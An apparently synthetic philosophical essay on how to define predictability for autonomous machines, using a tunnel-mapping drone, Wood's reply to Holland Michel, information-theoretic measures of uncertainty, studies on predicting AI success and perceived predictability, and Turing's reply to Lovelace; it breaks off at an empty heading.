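# Unforeseen actions and unpredictable systems: how to define predictability for autonomous machines

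## A drone in a tunnel network: the distinction and the argument for it

In the debate about autonomous machines, predictability is the degree to which someone can say beforehand what a machine will do. An autonomous machine carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include a vacuum cleaner navigating a flat, a survey drone in a mine, and a ship's gun that picks out incoming missiles and fires on them. Much of the argument about predictability concerns weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both use "autonomous weapon" for a system that selects and engages targets without human intervention, and diplomats discuss such systems in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Holland Michel (2020) observed at the start of *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament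 Research (UNIDIR), that predictability is widely considered vital in any such system.

People agree that machines should be predictable, but not on what "predictable" means. In its press release for Holland Michel's study *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR acknowledged "significant ambiguity" about the term's meaning. The first of the study's five recommendations was that everyone adopt a common taxonomy, according to the summary *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) tied predictability to the question of what an AI system will do.

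That question can mean two things. Somebody who asks it may want to know what the system will actually do next Tuesday, which depends on what happens to it that day, or what it would do if a particular thing happened. A person can be excellent at predicting the second and hopeless at predicting the first, and much of the worry about unpredictable machines comes from confusing the two. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood drew the distinction in 2024, in reply to an example of Holland Michel's.

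### The drone and its operators

The example is a fully autonomous drone sent to map a network of tunnels. Holland Michel stipulates that it is exceptionally reliable and performs as its makers say it does. Its operators have never seen the tunnels, so they cannot anticipate what the drone will run into. Holland Michel therefore concludes that "they will not know in advance what exact actions the drone will take".

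Holland Michel does not say how the drone chooses its route, so suppose its programmers told it to fly left at each fork if the left passage is open, and right if it is blocked, and that every way through the network passes ten forks. There are then 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, possible routes. An operator who knows the instruction but nothing about the tunnels cannot predict which route the drone will take. If she also had a list of the blocked passages, she could work out the route by hand.

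The drone's *inputs* are everything that reaches it from outside and can affect what it does: the returns from its laser scanner, the images from its camera, a recall signal from the entrance. A *situation* is a description of circumstances in human words, such as "passage blocked". One situation covers a great many inputs. A rockfall, a steel door and a flooded dip all block a passage but produce different scanner returns, and the same rockfall produces different returns from two metres than from ten. The drone's *rule* maps inputs to actions. Here the programmers wrote the rule as a sentence, but they could instead have trained a neural network on thousands of practice flights, in which case the rule would consist of the numerical weights produced by training.

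The rule usually depends on the machine's internal state as well. If the drone also heads for home once its battery drops below 30 per cent, it will act differently at the same fork early and late in the flight. A system is *determinate* if the same input and the same internal state always give the same action. The drone with the battery instruction is therefore still determinate, but a drone that tossed a coin at each fork would not be.

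Whether a system is determinate is a separate question from whether it is *opaque*, meaning that people cannot work out its rule from how it is built. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, distinguishes two causes of opacity. The obstacle may be practical, because the program contains so many interlocking functions that no one could feasibly work through them, although in principle someone might. It may also be deeper, as with neural networks, where even the engineer who trained the system cannot track what it has learned. Opaque systems are popularly called "black boxes" because their inputs and outputs are visible but the process between them is hidden. A neural network with fixed weights and no random element in its operation is both determinate and opaque, since it will turn the same way every time it gets the same scan, but nobody can say why.

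Last, there is the *predictor*, the person or program doing the predicting, with particular knowledge at a particular time. Calling a machine simply "predictable" leaves the predictor out, which is a problem because what can be foreseen depends on who is predicting and when. The tunnel drone's programmer can foresee things that a newly posted operator cannot, and both can foresee more after a scout returns with a sketch of the tunnels.

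### Three senses of "predictable"

Holland Michel distinguished three kinds of predictability. *Technical* predictability is whether a system performs in use as it did in testing, *operational* predictability is whether anyone can anticipate its individual actions, and the predictability of *effects* is whether anyone can anticipate the results of using it. In the tunnel case, the drone's technical predictability is high by stipulation, and its operators may also have a fair idea of the effects, since they will have a map by evening. But the drone lacks operational predictability because it was built to handle situations that nobody could describe beforehand. If the operators could have described them, they could have sent a machine with a fixed flight plan.

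So poor workmanship does not explain the shortfall. Holland Michel attributes a degree of it to *all* autonomous systems. Taken literally, this claim covers even the vacuum cleaner, whose owner does not know where the chairs will be. That breadth limits its use, because a shortfall that every autonomous machine has to some degree cannot, by its presence alone, distinguish the machines people should worry about from the rest.

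Another problem with the operational sense is that it lumps together ignorance of the environment and ignorance of the system. Before the flight, nobody can say which way the drone that follows the one-sentence instruction will turn at the fourth fork, and the same is true of a drone steered by an opaque network. Both therefore have low operational predictability. If the operator is then given a complete survey of the tunnels, including the rubble, she can predict the first drone's turns. The survey may hardly help her predict the second drone's turns, because she still does not know how the network will respond to what the drone encounters.

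The stipulation of high technical predictability also needs scrutiny, because it is easier to grant in a thought experiment than in the field. In *Known Unknowns*, a follow-up study of the data that autonomous military systems depend on, Holland Michel (2021) argued that such systems cannot always be expected to perform as well in real use as in development or testing. The right data is hard to gather because conflict zones are harsh and changeable, and contain people who are trying to fool the machine. When UNIDIR announced the study, he described the ways in which autonomous systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The tunnel drone, for example, might mistake a cloud of settling dust for a wall and turn back. An operator who had been told about the dust would have wrongly predicted that the drone would fly on. This surprise differs from the one in the original case, where the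 operators had not made a wrong prediction but lacked the information to predict what the drone would do.

### Wood's reply

Wood, who works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, came to the tunnel case through a dispute about explainable AI, a research programme that tries to make opaque systems produce reasons for their outputs. Military bodies have asked for explainability in weapons, but Wood thinks it helps engineers a great deal and soldiers rather little. He argues that predictability is the critical value for the person who has to deploy a system. The obvious objection is that if opaque systems are unpredictable by nature, they cannot offer what he recommends, which is why he is interested in what "unpredictable" means.

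Wood takes his definition of intelligence from the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines it as the capacity to adapt to an environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. He concedes that anything that fits this definition will sometimes surprise people. Its trainers cannot have shown it every scenario from every angle in every kind of weather, so it may do something new when it meets a new scenario, or a familiar one from a new angle. Wood also agrees with Holland Michel that the drone's exact actions cannot be known in advance, but he denies that this makes the drone "unpredictable (in some troubling sense)". He remarks that human soldiers sent into the same tunnels would be no easier to forecast, and neither would a fully determinate computer system in which each input has one clear output.

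His reply takes up less than a paragraph. Written out as steps, it runs like this:

1. In an unscripted environment, nobody knows in advance which inputs a system will receive.
2. So nobody can foresee the exact actions of a system there, even if the system is fully determinate.
3. A fully determinate system is not troubling for that reason.
4. So a failure to foresee a system's exact actions is not enough to make its unpredictability troubling.
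5. What matters for responsible use is knowing what the system would do given various inputs.

Wood does not define "troubling". A workable reading is that a failure of prediction is troubling when it gives someone a reason to restrict, redesign or refuse to use a system.

The step from unknown inputs to unforeseeable actions fails for a machine that does the same thing whatever it meets. If a drone flies straight ahead for ninety seconds and then lands, its operators can foresee every move even if they know nothing about the tunnel. Wood is plainly thinking of systems whose actions vary with their inputs, and for those the step is sound, given the modest further assumption that the operators have no other source of information about the flight. "Nobody knows the inputs" also has to mean that nobody knows them in enough detail to determine the actions, since operators generally know something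 about them. For example, they might know that the tunnels are man-made and about two metres high, and could then forecast that the drone will stay below two metres.

The argument depends most on its third claim, that a determinate system is not troubling merely because nobody can foresee its exact actions. Wood does not defend this claim separately at that point, but his paper provides material for a defence. Many warships carry anti-missile guns that identify threats mainly by the speed and heading of approaching objects. Militaries have used such weapons for decades. The crew cannot predict when the gun will next fire or at what, because they do not know what will next fly towards the ship. Wood notes that critics of autonomous weapons seldom object to such missile defences, even those that can shoot down aircraft with people in them.

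The lack of objections from critics is weak evidence that there is nothing to object to, since they may not have addressed the matter yet. A thermostat is a better example. Its owner does not know next week's weather, so she cannot say when the heating will come on, but she knows it will come on whenever the room falls below eighteen degrees. It would be very odd to call the thermostat unpredictable and ask the manufacturer to fix it. Anyone who wants to reject the third claim has to explain what is wrong with the thermostat or find a relevant difference between it and the drone. The most obvious difference is that a thermostat cannot shoot anyone, but that is a difference in what is at stake when a prediction fails, so the thermostat is still an example of unforeseeable actions that trouble nobody.

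One such case is enough to refute the general view that a system's unpredictability is troubling whenever nobody can foresee its exact actions. Steps 1 and 2 supply a system whose exact actions nobody can foresee, and step 3 states that this system is not troubling on that account. It follows that the general view is false, which is step 4. The argument up to that point is valid, so anyone who rejects step 4 must reject at least one of the first three steps.

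The conclusion in step 4 is also modest. The drone may still be troubling for some other reason, such as a tendency to mistake dust for walls. Nor does the conclusion refute what Holland Michel wrote about the tunnels. He described a degree of inherent operational unpredictability there, but did not say it was a cause for concern. The argument is directed at readers who take his remark, which is true, as a criticism of drones.

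### The claim that does not follow

Wood concludes from this result that the question should be whether people can predict what will happen given various inputs, rather than simply whether they can predict what will happen. But this conclusion, step 5, does not follow from the first four steps. They show that one kind of ignorance is not sufficient for trouble, but not which kind of knowledge is sufficient for responsible use. Someone could accept all four and still think we should ask how often the system fails, how bad its worst failure could be, or whether a person can switch it off in time.

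One of Wood's own examples is hard to reconcile with step 5. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition within a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, AI pilots reliably outperformed human ones in several areas of close-range air combat. Wood considers these AI pilots almost certain to be opaque in some of their decisions, but this does not alarm him, because a fight between jets carries far less chance of hitting the wrong target. He may well be right, but his reassurance depends on the setting having few bystanders to hit, rather than on whether anyone could say what the AI pilot would do given a particular radar picture.

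Step 5 needs its own defence, but first it needs a clearer statement, because "what matters" can mean two things. It may mean that knowing what a system would do given various inputs is *enough* for using it responsibly, or that such knowledge is *required*, so that nobody should deploy a system without it. In his discussion of simpler weapons, Wood favours the first reading, though his confidence varies. He says that if a combatant can reliably predict how a weapon will function where he plans to deploy it, that "may suffice" for responsible and safe use. A few sentences later, he says that knowing when the weapon will function correctly and when it will not, and responding accordingly, "will suffice" for ethical and legal use. A critic would mostly want to argue about whether such knowledge does suffice or only may. The dogfight case suggests that Wood does not think the knowledge is always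 required.

His wording also shifts between situations and inputs. He writes that people know what determinate systems will do "given certain situations", and then asks whether they can predict what will happen given "various inputs". The two are nearly the same for the drone with the one-sentence instruction, because that instruction is written in terms of open and blocked passages. They can differ for a trained network. Operators think in terms of situations, but the network responds to the pattern of light on a particular heap of rubble, so it may fly past one heap and turn back at another that any person would describe in the same words. What an operator has learned about the drone's behaviour at blocked passages may therefore hold only for the heaps it has met so far.

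Even with the wording tidied up, there are at least three reasons to doubt that we should ask for predictions from inputs. One is that a rule can be completely fixed and still take too long to calculate. Imagine that the drone decides each turn by a very long chain of arithmetic on its scan of the fork, with every step depending on the one before. The system is determinate, since the same scan always gives the same turn, and the programmers have published all the code. An operator who has both the scan and the code still cannot work out which way the drone will go before it has gone.

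The next doubt arises from the opposite case, since people can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to predict any of the moves that lead to it. Suppose the drone always keeps the left-hand wall beside it, in a connected network with no loops or blocked passages. Whatever the layout, it will go down every passage and return to the entrance. Its operators can promise a complete map even though they cannot say what it will do at any fork. If they care only about the map, a catalogue of what the drone would do given each possible scan seems to contain a lot of knowledge they do not need.

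When a machine has learned its rule from data, there may be nobody who knows the rule. The operator of the opaque drone can have the exact scan and still have only the drone's record at other forks to base a prediction on. Whether that record supports a prediction about this fork is partly an empirical question, and Wood's argument does not answer it.

He is aware of this. For the sake of argument, he grants the pessimistic view that opacity alone undermines people's ability to predict what a system will do given particular inputs, then asks whether explainable AI would solve the problem. In a footnote, he says the pessimistic view need not be true, since extensive training, testing and evaluation may make up for opacity. Later in the paper he largely withdraws the concession. He expects responsibly developed systems to be generally predictable but capable of acting unpredictably, like a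 well-trained army dog, which its handler can read far better than a stranger can.

The concession doesn't affect steps 1 to 4, which need only a determinate system that everyone understands, but it matters a good deal for step 5. If opacity prevents people from predicting what a drone will do from its inputs, and responsible use requires such prediction, then an opaque drone fails Wood's own standard, which the transparent drone was found to meet.

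Wood doesn't think a system that operates without human supervision could tell operators what to expect by explaining itself before it sets out. As in the tunnel case, nobody knows what the system will encounter, or from what angle, at what temperature and in what light, and any of these may affect its decision. An explanation given in advance would have to list every factor that might come up. The full list would be too long to be useful, and a shortened one would leave out combinations that might matter.

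This is a good argument against explanations in advance, but it applies equally to predictions in advance. A full catalogue of what the drone would do given each possible input would be at least as unwieldy as a full list of the factors that might influence it. People can have the knowledge required by step 5 only if it comes in a more compact form. A rule short enough to remember, like the thermostat's, would do. The practised feel for a system that Wood credits to the dog handler might also do, if people can acquire it for machines. However, he cites no trials in which handlers tried to forecast what an AI system would do.

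Wood leaves out systems that go on changing their rule after deployment by learning from what they meet in use. He does this to keep the argument simple, but remarks that such systems can produce "much deeper types of unpredictability". Suppose the operators spend a month finding out how the drone behaves at rockfalls, steel doors and flooded dips. If the drone has meanwhile revised its rule in the light of its last three flights, part of what they found out no longer applies. Wood reports that Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo, who hold that machine learning makes AI-enabled weapons inherently unpredictable, base their objection on exactly this sort of learning, so the argument from the tunnels does not address it. He also cites a paper on the legal review of weapons in which, by his account, McFarland and Assaad argue that learning in use makes that review much more stringent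 but does not by default make the weapon unlawful or inherently unpredictable.

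## A definition of predictability relative to inputs

Wood wants people to be able to predict what a system will do given various inputs. That standard is too short to apply as it stands. It leaves open who the people are, what they know, which inputs count, and how detailed and accurate their predictions have to be. Filling those gaps gives a longer sentence:

*This predictor, with this knowledge, can say what this system would do, for this range of inputs, at this grain, over this horizon, with this accuracy.*

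*Input-conditional predictability* is the ability to say what a system would do given particular inputs. For example, a sergeant who has trained with the tunnel drone for a week can say whether it would go left, go right or turn back at any dry junction at least a metre wide. Her predictions cover its behaviour until it leaves the junction, and nineteen in twenty are right. Together, these details make a complete claim that somebody could test in an afternoon. She could not make an *unconditional prediction* of what the drone will do on its next flight without having seen the tunnels.

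A true claim can become false if any one of its terms changes. For example, a clerk who has never watched the drone could not match the sergeant's score. The sergeant herself might not match it at flooded junctions, where she has never seen the drone fly.

*Grain* is how finely someone describes the inputs or the actions. If the sergeant had to predict the drone's speed to the nearest centimetre per second, she would fail for almost every input. If she only had to predict that it would stay inside the tunnels, she could do so without ever having seen it. Almost any machine is predictable if its actions are described coarsely enough and unpredictable if they are described finely enough, so a claim of predictability means little without the grain. Describing the inputs coarsely makes prediction harder, however, because the drone may respond differently to two obstacles that both count as "blocked".

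The *horizon* is how far ahead the prediction reaches. If the sergeant is right nineteen times in twenty at each junction, and her errors at different junctions are independent, she will be right at ten junctions in a row about 60 per cent of the time. Her *accuracy* also depends on how she averages over inputs. If one junction in twenty has a steel door, she could be right nineteen times in twenty overall while being wrong at every door. Anyone who needs an assurance about each input has to require this accuracy at every input in the range.

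### Inputs that never arrive

The definition uses the words "would do" so that it also covers inputs the system never receives. Suppose operators say, "If we send the recall signal, the drone comes back," and then finish the flight without sending it. In elementary logic, an "if ... then" sentence whose first half is false counts as true, so theirs would be true even of a drone with no radio. They meant the stronger claim that the drone would have come back if they had sent the signal, and they rely on that claim when they let it fly.

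If only the inputs that actually arrive counted, predictability would also depend on luck. A predictor who has no idea what the drone does at blocked junctions would get everything right on a flight with no blocked junctions. But the operators have to decide at take-off, when nobody knows whether the drone will meet one.

Nobody can observe a system's response to an input it never receives. Engineers can test some of these inputs by feeding recorded or invented scans to a copy of the drone on a bench. For the rest, a predictor who does not know the rule has to extrapolate from past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can predict from past behaviour, assuming that the system is competent and chooses whatever action scores best according to its own internal model of the world.

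In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each turns out in ordinary patients. Blood pressure also influences the result, and some new patients take a second drug that fixes theirs at an improved level. An observer wants to predict which treatment the AI would choose for these new patients. The researchers wrote down two models that the AI might have. For ordinary patients, the models match on everything the observer could record, including a good result for 40 per cent with treatment 0 and for 60 per cent with treatment 1. For patients on the second drug, the first model predicts that treatment 0 works for 20 per cent and treatment 1 for 80 per cent, while the second predicts 80 and 40 per cent. An AI with the first model would therefore prescribe treatment 1, and an AI with the second would prescribe treatment 0. More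 records from ordinary patients would not help the observer tell which model the AI has.

Bellot and colleagues call an AI *weakly predictable* in a new condition if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for an operator if the action she can rule out is the dangerous one. In the medical example, she can't rule out either action. They also proved a test for when the observer can rule out an action. Loosely, her chances improve if the new condition was common in the old data. Their result applies to people who can only watch the system and its outcomes. A person who could inspect the AI's model of its patients would have different knowledge, and so would be a different predictor under the definition.

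### Memory and feedback

So far each action has depended on one input. A drone with an internal state may act differently at the same junction on different visits, as the drone that heads home on a low battery does. For a drone without memory that meets three types of junction, a predictor needs three conditional predictions. If the drone's choice at the tenth junction can depend on everything it has met since take-off, she has to consider the whole sequence of junctions, and there are 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, possible sequences. She can still predict the drone's choice if a short summary of the past is enough, such as the battery level or the number of dead ends so far. But she has to know that summary, or the state at take-off and every input since.

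Feedback can also spoil a test of predictability, because the drone's actions change its later inputs. A drone that goes left will scan whatever lies down the left passage, and its rotors stir up dust that its scanner then picks up. Suppose a tester gives the predictor a complete log of a flight's inputs and asks her for the actions. At the first junction, the drone chose its direction by tossing a coin. The left passage was brick and the right one was bare rock. The log shows brick straight after the junction, so she correctly answers "left". She inferred the result of the coin toss from its consequences, so her answer is not evidence that anyone could have foreseen it.

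In a fair test, the tester gives her only the inputs up to the moment of each action. The tester can instead give her a full survey of the tunnels and let her work out the inputs and the actions together. This is harder because she has to know how the surroundings respond to the drone as well as how the drone responds to them. Mistakes also carry over, so if she is wrong at the third junction, she goes on to predict what the drone would do in a passage it never enters.

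### Separating the sources of uncertainty

Information theory offers a way to measure how much of a predictor's uncertainty comes from the inputs. Its basic quantity is *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the predictor is about which of several things will happen. If the predictor gives an event probability p, the event carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise when it happens. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit, a one-in-eight event carries three, and a certain event carries none. Entropy is the average surprise, with each possibility weighted by its probability.

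Let each junction be open to the left with probability 0.5, open to the right with probability 0.3, and blocked with probability 0.2. For simplicity, treat these three situations as the inputs. Drone 1 goes left, goes right or turns back accordingly. Before the flight, an operator who knows the rule and the odds is uncertain about its action A at a junction by

H(A) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits.

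For comparison, three equally likely actions would give 1.58 bits. Now write X for the input. The *conditional entropy* H(A|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after she learns the input. The *mutual information* I(A;X) is the amount by which learning the input reduces her uncertainty. By definition, then,

H(A) = I(A;X) + H(A|X).

For drone 1, H(A|X) is zero, because an operator who hears that the junction is blocked knows the drone will turn back. All 1.49 bits of H(A) come from her ignorance of the tunnels. Drone 2 does not use its scanner and picks the same three actions at random, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its H(A) is also 1.49 bits, but learning about the junction does not help the operator predict its action, so H(A|X) is 1.49 bits too.

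Someone who only counted the turns over many flights could not tell these two drones apart. Over ten independent junctions, the operator's uncertainty about either drone adds up to almost 15 bits. Even drone 1's most likely route, ten left turns in a row, has a probability of only 0.5 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 1,000. Yet drone 1 is as predictable from its inputs as a machine can be.

When uncertainty remains after the predictor learns the input, the system may contain an element of chance, or she may not know its rule. Writing R for the rule separates the two:

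H(A|X) = H(A|X,R) + I(A;R|X).

H(A|X,R) is the uncertainty left to someone who knows both the input and the rule, so it measures chance in the system. I(A;R|X) is how much the predictor would gain by learning the rule when she already has the input, so it measures her ignorance of the rule. (If the system has an internal state, X has to include it.)

Drone 3 is determinate, and the operator knows that it takes the open passage wherever there is one. She does not know what it is programmed to do at a blocked junction, and thinks it equally likely to turn back or push through the obstruction. Her uncertainty is therefore one bit at blocked junctions and zero elsewhere. Since a fifth of the junctions are blocked, H(A|X) is 0.2 bits.

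| Uncertainty per junction, in bits | Drone 1 (follows a known rule) | Drone 2 (picks at random) | Drone 3 (follows a partly known rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, before learning the input | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.69 |
| Removed by learning the input | 1.49 | 0 | 1.49 |
| Remaining because of chance in the drone | 0 | 1.49 | 0 |
| Remaining because of ignorance of the rule | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Drone 3 is almost as predictable as drone 1 on average, with 0.2 bits of uncertainty, but all of that uncertainty is at the blocked junctions, which may be the ones that matter most. If only one junction in a thousand were blocked, the average would fall to 0.001 bits, but the operator would know no more about what the drone does at a blocked one. She should therefore look at the uncertainty for each input as well as the average.

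Ignorance of a rule also differs from chance in that experience can remove it. A drone that tossed a coin at every blocked junction would have the same 0.2 bits per junction, adding up to 2 bits over ten junctions, because earlier tosses would not help the operator predict later ones. For drone 3, the total over ten junctions is only 0.89 bits, because the first blocked junction shows the operator the rule and she is certain from then on.

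The probabilities in these sums are the operator's own, and she can be wrong. If she is certain that drone 3 turns back at blocked junctions, but it pushes through, her entropy is zero and she is wrong at every blocked junction. The accuracy in the definition must therefore be measured by comparing her forecasts with what the system does. One common measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. When forecasting whether drone 3 will push through, the operator who is certain and wrong averages 0.20 over all the junctions, while one who gives even odds at blocked junctions averages 0.05.

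Measuring predictability by entropy also means assuming that anyone who knows the rule can work out its consequences. H(A|X,R) is zero for every determinate system, even one whose next move would take a century to calculate.

### Who is predicting

The operator is uncertain about drone 3 because she doesn't know its rule. For the programmer who wrote the rule, H(A|X) is zero, even though the drone and the tunnels are the same. Wood makes the point with his dog, Buddy, whom he walks every day. He can recognise at least six kinds of sniffing, where a stranger just sees a dog sniffing. Buddy may be looking for a place to relieve himself, checking whether there is food, or trying to find food he knows is there before anyone stops him. In that last case, Wood has to leash him at once, since some common human foods can kill a dog.

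The sniffing is a clue to Buddy's internal state, but the stranger cannot interpret it. Wood doubts that instructions would help much. If he explains that the sniffing is faster and more frantic when Buddy knows there is food, the stranger will want to know "faster and more frantic than what?" He also thinks general theory is no substitute for familiarity. An animal psychologist may understand what drives dogs and still predict a particular dog's behavior far worse than its handler does.

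Owners and strangers plausibly differ in how well they can predict a dog, but the only evidence of Wood's success rate is his own account. A simple test would be to film the walks, stop each film at the first sniff, and ask Wood, a psychologist and a stranger what Buddy will do next.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a comparison of this type on AI agents, with computer models as the predictors. It comes from earlier work by Burnell and others on the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents attempt navigation tasks. The models predicted whether a given agent would succeed at a given task. Always predicting the more common result gave a Brier score of 0.453. Using each agent's own success rate reduced this to 0.176. A model that also used three features of the task (the reward's size, its distance and one coordinate of its position) reached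 0.154. The agents and tasks were the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from the predictors and the information they used.

### Predicting success instead of actions

Those models forecast whether an agent would succeed, not how it would move. Zhou and colleagues base their definition of predictability on forecasts like these. They consider an AI system predictable to the extent that people can anticipate its *validity indicators*, which are measurable results such as correctness or safety. They think foreseeing the full output is often impractical and sometimes undesirable. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech may want the wording to be surprising, but it wants to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid giving offence and sell the product.

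They take a family of predictors that stay within a fixed limit on computing power, data or memory, and find the one whose forecasts of validity score best on average. That predictor's score is the measure of how unpredictable the system is. A system can therefore be unpredictable for simple predictors but predictable for more powerful ones. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for language models, adapts this definition to single prompts. Its predictors, called assessors, estimate from a prompt the probability that the model's answer will be valid.

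Like the definition at the start of the section, this one makes predictability relative to a predictor. But Zhou and colleagues use the best predictor in a family, which could be a program that nobody present has. People can predict less well than the best predictor does. Zhou and colleagues mention that people's estimates of how hard a question is are a good guide to where language models go wrong, yet people make poor use of these estimates when they try to catch the errors. Anyone who has to rely on the sergeant needs to know how well she predicts, which the score of the best available method does not measure.

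People can also foresee a system's actions without being able to foresee its success, and vice versa. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a classifier that attaches the same label to everything. Anyone can predict its label for the next picture, but to predict whether that label will be right, they have to classify the picture themselves. With a model that always fails, anyone can predict the failure, even if nobody can guess which wrong answer it will give. Because such a model counts as fully predictable on their measure, Zhou and colleagues recommend trading predictability off against performance instead of pursuing it alone.

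Success depends on the world as well as the system. Two junctions can produce identical scans, and the drone will go left at both if it is determinate and in the same state. If the left passage is sound at one and about to collapse at the other, someone who could perfectly predict the drone's actions from its inputs would foresee both turns but not know which would end well. A forecast of success may be more useful to a commander deciding whether to send the drone, but a soldier walking beside it needs to know which way it will turn.

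### Reliability

A system that fails constantly is unreliable, but it is still predictable if people can foresee the failures. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues make this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary they compiled after consulting experts from engineering, medicine, defence and other fields about obstacles to the use of autonomous systems. They define reliability as the extent to which a system does or does not fail, and note that "failing could be predictable". Taddeo and colleagues also apply the problem of predictability to both correct and incorrect outcomes. They ask whether anyone could have foreseen an outcome when the system went into use, regardless of whether it follows logically from the way the system works.

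Zhou and colleagues illustrate the practical consequences of this distinction with six imaginary driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5 per cent. System A's success depends on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is. Predicting systems C and D requires knowing both, and systems E and F show no simple pattern even when both are known. Someone who owns a car with system A can choose her roads accordingly, but with system E she has to accept the same poor odds on every trip. Wood similarly observes that good dog handlers know when an animal will predictably misbehave and treat that as a limit on where to use it.

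A system can be highly reliable without being predictable. If a drone completes 999 of every 1,000 flights and nobody knows what causes the remaining failure, its operators can forecast success with great confidence, but they cannot say which inputs would make it fail or what it would do then.

### Explanations and the feeling of being able to predict

Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities. According to UNIDIR's summary of the study, AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. An explanation gives the reasons for something a system did, usually afterwards, whereas a prediction concerns what it would do. An explanation that conveys the rule a system follows also lets people predict its behaviour. If the owner of a thermostat learns that the heating came on because the room fell below eighteen degrees,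 she also knows that it will come on tomorrow if the room gets that cold again.

Explanations of opaque systems often convey much less. Wood cites Rudin's example of a system that identifies a photograph of a dog. One heatmap of the photograph shows which parts the system treated as evidence for a Siberian husky, and a second heatmap of the same photograph shows the evidence for a transverse flute. The two look very similar. A person who saw only one of them could not tell which label it was meant to explain, so it would help little in predicting the label on the next photograph.

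An explanation can also make people feel better able to predict a system without making them any better at it. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire to measure this feeling, with six statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Its three facets are whether people feel they have seen enough of the system to predict it (*epistemic*), whether its behaviour seems consistent to them (*aleatory*), and whether, all things considered, they feel able to say what it will do (*effective*). The epistemic and aleatory facets roughly match ignorance of the rule and chance in the system. In the entropy equation those two parts add up exactly to H(A|X), but Schuff and colleagues argue that the feeling of predictability is more than the sum of its parts. In their tests, scores on the three facets correlated at about 0.9, so they consider a single overall score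 justified.

They then compared the feeling with actual performance. Two hundred people each saw twenty verdicts from a simple program that judges whether a restaurant review is positive or negative by adding up scores for its words. The participants then predicted its verdicts on new sentences. Some also saw how much each word had counted, either as a heatmap over the sentence or as a bar chart. Those who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict the program than those who saw bar charts, although both showed the same information. The format had no detectable effect on how many verdicts they predicted correctly.

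For two other groups, Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the word scores, which made the program partly random. Those participants predicted worse but did not report feeling less able to predict. Each noisy group had only 25 people, so the study could have missed a modest drop in confidence. Across all participants, the correlation between feeling able to predict and predicting correctly was 0.05, which is close to zero. But in a statistical model that also accounted for trust, time taken and other factors, people who felt more able to predict did moderately better, so the feeling may carry some information.

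In an earlier test with a made-up program that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, people's ratings did depend on how much of the program's behaviour they had seen and how consistent it was. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the subject matter explains the difference. People have opinions about whether "Average food at best" is a compliment, but not about which class a coloured shape belongs to, so participants may have mistaken their own reading of a review for knowledge of the program's rule.

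## Why a fixed rule does not guarantee prediction

The participants who predicted the review program's verdicts had to guess its rule from twenty examples. Even a predictor who has the rule and the input may be unable to work out what a system will do. A determinate system has only one action for each input and internal state, and Wood infers from this that people know what such systems will do in given situations. The inference fails because the predictor may not know the input precisely enough, the calculation may take too long, or the system may react to her prediction.

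### Lovelace, Turing and surprise

The belief that a machine cannot surprise the people who instruct it is older than the electronic computer. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote a commentary on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She denied that the engine could originate anything, and wrote that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discussed several versions of this remark as objections to the idea that machines might think, including the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him.

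Turing's explanation is that he often did too little calculation, or did it in a hurry. He would assume that the voltage in one place equalled the voltage in another, forget that he had assumed it, and then find that the experiment came out differently. Anyone who had done the calculation properly would have expected the result, so the machine was unpredictable only to Turing and only until he checked his work.

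Turing also argued, more generally, that people who think machines cannot surprise us assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. He called this assumption useful but false, and easily mistaken for true. For example, someone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon without learning whether White can always win. Similarly, a programmer can specify every step a machine takes without knowing what the result will be. Lovelace's remark may survive this reply, because she was writing about what the engine could originate.

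Turing could have avoided his surprise about the voltages with ten minutes of careful work. Other surprises would remain after any feasible calculation, and these, unlike Turing's, give reason to doubt that a system is predictable just because it follows a fixed rule.

Turing made the case for that step with the example of a wheel that has three positions and clicks to the next one every second unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the positions. A small table gives the next position for each combination of present position and lever setting. With the table, the starting position and a record of the lever settings, anyone can work out whether the lamp will be lit at any later second. Turing observed that the same is true in principle of every digital computer, but the one then working in Manchester had about 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states, too many for anyone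 to list in a table. A predictor would have to work through the program step by step, and she would have no prediction until she finished.

An observer who does not have the program may be unable to predict even a small machine. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to an untried number, and he considered a thousand years a reasonable time for such an investigation. At one question every two seconds, an observer would by then have tried fewer than two in every million of the possible numbers. Turing did not prove that prediction was impossible, and many programs of that size would be easy to work out, such as one that adds 1. The observer in his example also does not know the rule. It is harder to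 explain how prediction can fail when the rule is public.

### Errors that double

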